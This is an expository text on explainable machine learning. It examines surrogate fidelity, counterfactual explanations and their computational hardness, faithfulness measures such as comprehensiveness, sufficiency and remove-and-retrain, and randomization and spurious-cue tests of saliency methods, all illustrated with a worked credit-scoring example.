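Different measures of fidelity can also rank surrogates in opposite orders. Over all 16 credit files, the surrogate that weights them equally has an R² of 0.85, and the one fitted close to the applicant has an R² of 0.41. Yet the first gets four of the 16 decisions wrong and the second gets none wrong. A surrogate that approved everybody would get only three wrong, because the lender denies three of the files. A lender who reported 85 per cent fidelity would be correctly describing how well the first surrogate fits the scores, but the applicant wants to know about the decision.

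Language models can now write surrogates with very high fidelity. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only the predictions of 32 models of outcomes after a stroke. Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a regression specified by an analyst. But they had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42. A surrogate that long is probably not much easier to read than the model.

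A surrogate that closely matches the model on a finite test set may still differ from it on other inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes stricter methods that require the surrogate to match the model exactly on every input, or at least on every plausible one. Matching outputs may not be enough if someone wants to study the surrogate in place of the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the use of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and finds that two models can agree in their predictions but not in their attributions.

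### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation does not require an imitation of the model. Wachter and colleagues proposed the method for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state the usual definition as an optimization problem: find the change δ that

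minimizes θ(δ), subject to f(x + δ) = y′,

where y′ is the output the person wanted and θ(δ) is the cost of the change.

Wachter and colleagues search for the new input x′ by minimizing

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d is a distance. They raise λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the input. Because a search can get stuck at a point that is only the best in its vicinity, they start it from several random places and keep the best result. The other end points can serve as alternative explanations.

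For the credit applicant, one can check all 16 files. The smallest changes that reverse the decision are removing either the short history or the high utilization.

### Which change is the smallest?

The answer depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school admission test (LSAT). They then asked what would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. One student had a GPA of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48 and an above-average prediction. Three distances gave three answers:

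| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences in the original units | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A negative GPA is impossible. The first distance produces one because it treats a point of GPA as equal to a point on the LSAT, although GPAs vary over a much smaller range. Wachter and colleagues recommend the third distance,

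d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of feature k from its own median. It tends to leave most features alone, which makes the explanation short. It would need some repair before a lender could use it on the four credit marks, because if most applicants lack a mark, its MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search also gave it fractional and negative values, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search separately for each permitted value. The counterfactuals for both black students in their sample then changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students, from the same network, did not change race. A feature's absence from a counterfactual is therefore not evidence that the model ignores it.

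An input can be very close to the original and still be useless as an explanation. In image classification, the same kind of search finds adversarial examples, in which changes a person can barely see alter the network's label. Wachter and colleagues suggest this happens because the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real ones. Researchers therefore often add a plausibility condition, which rejects any x′ that does not resemble real data.

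### Many valid answers

A prediction often has more than one good counterfactual. The credit applicant could also have got the loan with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries. This changes two entries instead of one, but may be the most useful answer for someone who suspects that both are mistakes. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, because a single one might name only something the applicant cannot change.

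Counterfactuals also differ in how much they guarantee. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) illustrates this with a model that recommends an outing for a friend. It recommends the beach on hot days, the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading gets the cinema. If she liked skiing, she would get the mountains, but a friend who likes skiing still gets the cinema on a mild day. Amgoud and Cooper call liking skiing a credulous reason, because it rules out the cinema only in some cases, and hot weather a sceptical one, because it rules out the cinema in every case. They prove that nearly all existing methods produce credulous reasons and differ only in how they rank them.

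Both of these reasons describe something absent that would have changed the result. A necessary reason is a part of the actual input, and replacing it with anything else is certain to change the result. The friend who likes reading has no necessary reason, because she would still get the cinema if she liked climbing instead, if the day were mild, or if she liked skiing and the day were mild. Her case is an instance of one of Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility theorems, that no method can always provide an explanation and also always provide this guarantee. They define nine such requirements, work out which are compatible, and arrive at five types of counterfactual.

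In the credit model, every denied applicant has both a short history and high utilization. Each is therefore necessary for any denial, which an applicant could not learn from one counterfactual about their own file. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because these reasons are short and cover many possible changes at once. They base this on general research about explanations and did not test the five types on users.

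### How hard is the search?

Anyone who can run the model can check whether a proposed change works, but finding the smallest change that works can be much harder. Artelt and colleagues collect the known results for different types of model. Fast algorithms exist for decision trees and for perceptrons, which compare a single weighted sum with a threshold. For neural networks built from ReLU units, and for several kinds of model that combine the outputs of other models, the problem is NP-complete. No algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the changed input to be plausible can make the problem NP-complete even for a perceptron.

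Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Artelt and colleagues consider the combined objective that Wachter and colleagues minimize, for models with yes-or-no features. They prove that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible value, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof translates logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into models, so an algorithm with such a guarantee could also solve the puzzles.

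These results concern the worst case, and they leave open most questions about continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that the usual search methods often find useful counterfactuals. A lender with a complex model can truthfully tell an applicant that a certain change would have secured the loan, but may be unable to establish that no smaller change would have. Amgoud and Cooper prove that even checking whether a given change is the smallest is hard in general.

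### Changing the file and changing the facts

The search changes some entries in the file and holds the others fixed. This is appropriate for finding errors, because if a credit bureau misreported the applicant's utilization, correcting it would change only that entry. Wachter and colleagues give this as one reason for not using a causal model, along with the difficulty of building an accurate one.

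Applicants who want a better decision need recourse, meaning something they can do to get one. Holding the other entries fixed can be misleading here. The model gives a score of 5.5 to someone who has the delinquency and the recent inquiries but no short history. However, a credit history only gets longer with time, and by then the inquiries would no longer be recent, so the score would be 3 if nothing else changed. In other cases, an action's side effects may make things worse, or no action may be available. A method that excludes features people cannot change, such as age, may find no counterfactual.

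Some researchers use structural causal models to work out how an action would affect the other features. Artelt and colleagues point out that these models are usually unknown, so someone has to estimate them from data or build them with experts' help. Existing results on computational hardness do not cover this causal version of the problem.

The lender may also change its model while the applicant is acting on the advice. Suppose the applicant pays down the debt to reach 5.5, but the lender meanwhile lowers its threshold from 6 to 5. The lender would deny the second application too, although the counterfactual was correct when the applicant received it. A robust counterfactual has to work for every model in a specified set. To be approved under both thresholds, the applicant would have to make two changes, such as paying down the debt and waiting until the inquiries were no longer recent.

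## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and how is that measured?

A list of feature scores is harder to check than a counterfactual explanation, because a score of 2 for short history does not correspond to any specific change to the file. Researchers usually require the scores to be faithful to the model, not just plausible, meaning convincing to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often did not say which of the two they were testing. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for instance if a judge relies on it to understand why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

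### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure only plausibility. To recognize a faithful explanation, people would already have to understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with features that experts have marked as relevant doesn't measure faithfulness either, because those are the features the model should have relied on. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road. A heat map that highlights the road is correct for this classifier, but it scores lower on a test of whether the highlighted pixels lie inside a box drawn around the car.

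An explanation can match human judgment without being faithful to the model. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues for models that classify text, includes a task about reports of medical trials. The words to which one network gave the most attention (an internal weighting of the words it reads) matched the annotators' choices far better than random words did, with a score of 0.51 against 0.01. But removing either set of words hardly changed the network's prediction.

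Improved user performance is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Researchers also have no answer key for a real model. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, nobody would need to estimate which features were important to a model if they already knew. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind them:

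- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They do not endorse these assumptions. They also object to the habit of refuting methods by counterexample, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

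### Measures that remove features

Most measures remove features from the input and record what happens to the model's score s for the output being explained. Two of the best known come from *ERASER*. If R is the set of features that an explanation singles out, then

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the features the model relied on should lower the model's score. It should have low sufficiency, because those features alone should keep the score up. (Confusingly, a lower sufficiency number means that the features are closer to sufficient.) When the explanation is a list of word scores, R consists of the top-ranked words. *ERASER* also averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

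*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied these measures to SHAP explanations of a model that classifies human rights cases. An extra training penalty, meant to make the model fairer, worsened sufficiency in all five training runs but did not change classification accuracy. SHAP may not have become less accurate. If the retrained model relies on more words, even the best short list of words will be less sufficient.

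For images, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels gradually, from the most to the least important, and plot the probability of the predicted class. A second curve starts from an image without detail and restores the pixels in the same order. The measures are the areas under the two curves:

deletion = ∫₀¹ s(x without the top fraction t) dt,

insertion = ∫₀¹ s(top fraction t alone) dt.

A good explanation should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

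Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the values of the feature scores as well as their order. One subtracts a random change δ from the input and compares the fall in output that the scores φ predict with the actual fall:

infidelity(φ) = E[ (δ·φ − [s(x) − s(x − δ)])² ],

where δ·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its score, and E is the average over the random changes. Lower is better.

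Infidelity depends on which changes one tries. In the credit example, occlusion gave the denied applicant's four marks (short history H, high utilization U, delinquency D and inquiries I) scores of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, while Shapley values gave them 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. If δ removes one randomly chosen mark, the occlusion scores predict every fall exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values are off by 2 for H and for U, so their infidelity is 2. If δ removes all four marks, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 9.5 and have an infidelity of 0, while the occlusion scores predict a fall of 13.5 and have an infidelity of 16.

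Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The gradient minimizes infidelity for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion does so for the removal of one feature, and Shapley values do so for random subsets with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses. They present this as a way to unify the methods, but it also means that infidelity gives no basis for choosing between them unless there is an independent reason to care about one kind of change. The companion measure, sensitivity, is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that always gave the same scores would do perfectly on sensitivity, so this measure is not enough by itself.

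### Inputs unlike the training data

Each of the 16 possible credit files could belong to a real applicant, so removing marks from a file still leaves a realistic input. But a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the model fails on it, the missing pixels may have held information the model was using, or the model may handle unfamiliar images badly.

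This confound can be large. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

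Removal can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may label the image a balloon. For insertion, they reduce this problem by starting with a blurred copy of the image. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what is in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

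Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top t per cent in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for several values of t, with five training runs each time.

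A method scores better the more sharply accuracy falls when the features it ranks highest are removed and the model is retrained. This procedure was tested on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until informative features were removed.

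However, the retrained model is not the model that someone wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, which can differ from the features the original model uses. For example, the model discussed earlier reads only whether an applicant has missed a payment, in a population where everyone who missed a payment also paid a late fee. A correct explanation names the missed payment. If one deletes that entry from every file and retrains, the new model can use the late fee and be just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct explanation no credit until the late fee is deleted too.

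The retrained model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. The shape of the missing regions matters as well. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo blurred heat maps without using the model or the image. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, this cannot add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such confounds.

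Song and colleagues attribute this to blurred maps removing pixels in compact patches. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained model was still 71 per cent accurate after half the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28 per cent accurate when the deleted half was a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither deletion depended on what a model had learned. A better ROAR score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the competing maps are similarly smooth.

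Another solution is to train the model from the start on inputs with missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*) trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which some of the words were hidden. Hiding a word to test an explanation then gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. This doesn't help people who have to explain a model that somebody else has already trained.

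### Planting a known answer

Researchers can also construct a case in which they know which features are relevant, as Hooker and colleagues did with their 16 features. Yeh and colleagues describe the natural test, which is whether those features get the highest scores.

If researchers plant the answer only in the data, they cannot be sure the model learned it. A model may ignore one of four informative features because the other three are enough, or use a feature unrelated to the label to cancel noise in another. Writing the model's function by hand is safer because it plants the answer in the model itself.

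The credit formula is such a function. It does not use income, so a method that is supposed to describe the function should give income a score of zero. But there is no agreed score for short history, even though the whole formula is known. A researcher who set the correct score at 4 would mark Shapley values wrong, and one who set it at 2 would mark occlusion wrong. A planted answer can therefore expose a method that credits irrelevant features, but it cannot settle what a score should mean when features interact. A method that passes on a small formula may also fail on a large network.

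### When the measures disagree

Suppose the lender can give only two reasons for the denial, and the model's score for the full file is 9.5. The table shows how every possible pair of reasons performs.

| Reasons | Fall in score if they are removed | Score if only they remain |
|---|---|---|
| H and U | 4 | 4 |
| H and D, or U and D | 7 | 3 |
| H and I, or U and I | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| D and I | 5.5 | 5.5 |

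H and D are the better reasons by comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score by 7, while removing D and I lowers it by 5.5. But D and I are better by sufficiency, because the score is 5.5 with those two alone and 3 with H and D alone.

The reversal comes entirely from the 4 points that H and U add jointly. In a plain weighted sum, removing a set of marks would take away exactly the points that the set provides alone, so the two columns would be identical and the measures would always agree. Jacovi and Goldberg's third assumption is that contributions are independent in this way, and the credit model violates it. All the files are ordinary and the arithmetic is exact, so the disagreement is not due to strange inputs or sampling error.

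Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict at once. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of the same output, each of which scores best on a different measure. The conflict arises even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

Tests on real images show similar conflicts. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), layer-wise relevance propagation tied for the best deletion score on ImageNet, at 0.014, but its insertion score was only 0.28, compared with 0.50 for the best method. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such conflicts to the tests' different starting points. Deletion starts with the real image and tests the model on inputs close to it. Insertion starts far from the real image, with a black image in that paper's experiments, and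 favours maps that spread importance widely because they restore more of the secondary information early.

### What could justify a choice of measure?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Each measure completes it by specifying what the explanation is taken to claim, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness treats a list of reasons as the claim that the output depends on them, and tests it by comparing the output for the original input with the output when those reasons are removed. Sufficiency treats the same list as the claim that the reasons are enough to support the output. Infidelity treats the scores as predictions of how the output will change, tests them on many altered inputs, and averages the squared errors.

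They rewrite eight measures in this form, and each new version ranks all explanations exactly as the original did. In their view, the measures track different quantities, so better measurement would not make them agree. An explanation has to be accurate about something, and a list of reasons alone doesn't specify what it asserts. Jacovi and Goldberg had already moved in this direction in a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by proposing that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people read into it.

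The choices then have to be justified by how the explanation is used. Shanklin and colleagues try to justify them by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They test this approach on the Wells Fargo procedure for credit notices, which picks the factors with the largest Shapley values. They show that the procedure amounts to choosing the notice that, across random replacements of the applicant's factors, has the highest correlation between the fall in the score and the share of named factors replaced.

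The grounds they find help to choose the reference applicant but not to rank interacting factors. They leave the other two choices, the claim and the combining rule, for later work. So the framework identifies which choices need an argument, but gives only part of that argument in its main example.

An evaluator must also choose which output to explain. An applicant wants to know why they were denied, and a denial requires a score above 6. Removing any two marks brings the score to 6 or less, so every pair passes a comprehensiveness test on the decision. No two marks alone bring the score above 6, so every pair fails a sufficiency test, which means that two reasons cannot fully account for this denial. All six possible notices tie on both measures, so the measures no longer favor either {H, D} or {D, I}.

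### How severe is the test?

Watson instead wants explanations to be severely tested, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. She holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. A severe test rarely rejects a true claim or accepts a false one. Watson complains that popular explanation software reports neither error rate. LIME, for example, gives its coefficients without a margin of error or the size of the region in which they hold.

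This is one of three conceptual challenges he raises for the field. Another is that "faithful" can mean faithful to the model or to the system that produced the data. He traces the dispute over marginal and conditional scores to this ambiguity. The third is that the methods produce a single finished explanation, although explanation often works better as a conversation. For example, a doctor puzzled by a model's diagnosis may ask about cell biology, while the patient may ask what to do about the diagnosis.

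The credit table shows how severe each test is. A notice that names D and I scores 5.5 out of 9.5 on comprehensiveness. Two of the four marks picked at random would average about 6.1, and five of the six possible pairs would score at least 5.5. On sufficiency, no other pair does as well as D and I. The notice therefore passes a fairly demanding test of sufficiency but does not beat chance on comprehensiveness.

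Severity thus depends on the choices that Shanklin and colleagues describe, since nobody can calculate an error rate before deciding what counts as an error. They also say that their question comes first. But even a well-justified measure can be too easy to pass. Hooker and colleagues include two controls that don't use the model, a random ranking and a simple edge detector, and many popular methods did no better than random in their tests. Researchers can also check the measure itself by giving it explanations they know to be bad. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) does this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It produces explanations from only one of the three pieces of information that the generator normally receives, and checks whether each measure gives them worse scores.

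### Behaviour and internal computation

Some people may object that faithfulness concerns the steps by which a model reaches its output, so all of this misses the point. Shanklin and colleagues mention this as a possible rival view and reply that the eight measures share a different standard, the model's behaviour. But the measures agree partly because Shanklin and colleagues admit a measure to their framework only if it evaluates the model by its scores on the original input and on the comparison inputs.

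The two small networks add the credit model's 4 points in different ways but give the same output for every possible applicant, so any measure that compares applicants' files must give the same result for both. Such measures can't detect that an explanation describing the first network's steps is false of the second. Jacovi and Goldberg's first assumption, that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, would rule out this case by definition.

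Madsen and colleagues raise a related concern about post-hoc tools in general, which is that ordinary training does not tie an explanation to the computation behind the model's output. Testing a claim about that computation requires looking inside the model, for instance by changing the value of a single unit and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

Behavioural measures are still useful despite this objection. The applicant wants to know which entries in the file led to the denial and what would have happened without them, and the answer is the same whichever network the lender runs. But an engineer who plans to alter one of the units needs to know which network it is. Tests on altered files can confirm or refute a feature score as a description of how the output depends on the input, but they can't confirm it as a report of the model's reasoning, however many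 files are tested.

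## Do the explanations follow the model when they are tested?

Most of the well-known tests of post-hoc methods date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers. Researchers randomized the network to see whether its explanations changed, deleted the pixels an explanation ranked highest, or planted a misleading cue in the training data to see whether explanations revealed it. Tests from 2026 cover newer kinds of network, including a language model.

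### Randomizing the network

If someone replaced the credit model's 4, 3 and 2.5 points with random numbers, an explanation of the applicant's score should change. A method that kept producing the same list could not be describing the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output and continuing until no trained weights were left. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits and clothing.

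The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of the image. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the ReLU units, which gives much sharper pictures. Guided GradCAM combines this method with GradCAM.

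In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. They trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of these labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, because it has learned no real connection between the pictures and the labels. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

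Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two look very similar. They show why this happens in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which units in its immediate neighbourhood are active. That pattern differs between edges and uniform areas, so edges appear in the map even when the weights are random. People expect an explanation to highlight the object, and an object's outline consists of edges, so such a map is plausible whether or not it is faithful.

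Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its map of a bird photograph still showed the bird after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately. The correlation between the absolute values stayed high. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which for a black baseline is the pixel's own brightness, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network has learned.

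### Objections to the randomization test

Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on how one compares the maps. Two of its inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), had already made this point in a note about an earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They traced that paper's result for Integrated Gradients to ignoring signs and counting pixels that always score zero. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients scores them zero for every network. These ties push the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two different sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to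 zero. They agreed that viewers could still misread the pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the task. An image of a digit contains nothing else, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can match even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

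They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would not outline everything in the picture. In one, they joined photographs of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that came from a particular group of five. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so this task gave no reason to prefer either method.

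This shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But with an ordinary photograph of a single object, its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so the map would be of little help to an engineer looking for a fault.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. A method that produced pure noise would score extremely well, because two maps of noise do not resemble each other. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are also noisy, which may partly explain why they score well. Binder and colleagues also argue that faithful maps should keep some of their structure when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the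 grass blank before and after randomization.

The point about noise applies at every stage of the test, but the one about lower layers doesn't explain why the Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same at the end of the 2018 experiment, when no trained layers were left.

In recent work, the result of a randomization test still depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation by randomizing the last three layers of an image network. The similarity between the old and new maps was about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures, but between 0.45 and 0.56 on a third. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own importance maps. Vision transformers are image networks with the type of architecture that language models use. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps, which were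 smooth, was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they were identical up to scale. But the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 11 per cent, about what one would expect by chance.

The test can expose a method that ignores the model's weights, but it can also be easy to pass, and passing does not show that a method describes the weights correctly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the output of a fully randomized image network no longer depended on which patches of the image LIME and Kernel SHAP switched off. Both methods therefore gave blank maps, which the paper counted as having no similarity to the originals. *GeoXplain* (2026) tested several methods on the weather-forecasting model Aurora, and every method's maps faded to almost nothing once the whole network was random. Its appendix describes passing as necessary for a trustworthy attribution but not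 as proof of scientific validity.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The remove-and-retrain procedure compares methods by how much accuracy falls when a new network is trained without the pixels they rank highest. Hooker and colleagues applied it to 18 methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on every collection and at every level of removal from 10 to 90 per cent. They also did no better than an edge detector. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work, because deleting their top-ranked pixels quickly ruined the original network's accuracy.

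SmoothGrad, a popular technique that averages the maps from several slightly noisy copies of the image, makes the maps look cleaner but did not improve these results. A small change to it, either squaring the scores before averaging them or using their variance across the noisy copies, gave rankings far better than random. Squaring without the noisy copies gave only a small improvement. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the large gains, but they noticed that the successful rankings seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels.

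This makes the success hard to interpret, because blurring a map also makes the removed regions more compact, and blurring alone usually improved a map's result in the tests by Song and colleagues. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found signs of the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. When the researchers used Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation to choose which pixels to remove, a retrained network lost no accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. GradCAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. The paper's own method did slightly worse than GradCAM at first, but about as well once the researchers smoothed its maps.

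Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation with no information about the model can score better than one that identifies it perfectly. Suppose the label always equals the first of two coin flips, but a badly trained model relies on the second. A faithful explanation selects the second flip. Deleting that flip leaves the first in the data, so a retrained model can still predict every label. An explanation that selects the first flip for every model gets a better score.

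The poor results for the three basic methods are therefore stronger evidence than the good results for their variants. They are not conclusive either, because the retrained network may rely on different pixels from the original one. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that Integrated Gradients did poorly in this kind of test even though it satisfies the completeness axiom.

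Binder and colleagues instead left the network alone, replaced patches of the image with blurred ones, and checked how well each map's scores matched the changes in the output. This reversed part of the ranking:

| Method | When the weights become random | Remove and retrain | Match with the effects of blurring patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Worse than random | Weaker |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Worse than random | Weaker |
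| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Worse than random | Stronger |

Anyone who chose a method by the first test alone would have rejected the one that did best in the last test, where several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation also did well.

### Finding a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Researchers often call a model that relies on such a cue a "Clever Hans". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces.

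Explanations have exposed models that rely on irrelevant cues. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier that recognized horses in photographs. In some pictures, the method assigned the relevance to a small copyright tag in the corner instead of to the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

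Several things made this possible. The tag was visible, confined to a small area, and present in the images they explained. They used a program to group the heat maps of many horse pictures by similarity, and the tagged pictures formed their own clusters, so they did not have to notice the tag in a single map. Once they suspected the tag, they could confirm their suspicion by editing the pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues had a further advantage in their famous demonstration of LIME, which showed a network recognizing wolves by the snow behind them. They had deliberately chosen training photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow, so they knew what to look for.

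In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens without this knowledge. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, assess X-rays of knees, and recognize dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then tested the networks by adding the cue to images from other classes. They counted a network as relying on the cue if it switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

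They measured the similarity between maps on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. For the hospital tag on X-rays of hands, they found:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, network that relies on the tag: similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
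| Tagged image, normal network: similarity to the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All three methods highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it (second row). For dog breeds, the gradient's map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods did so reliably even when the researchers knew it was there.

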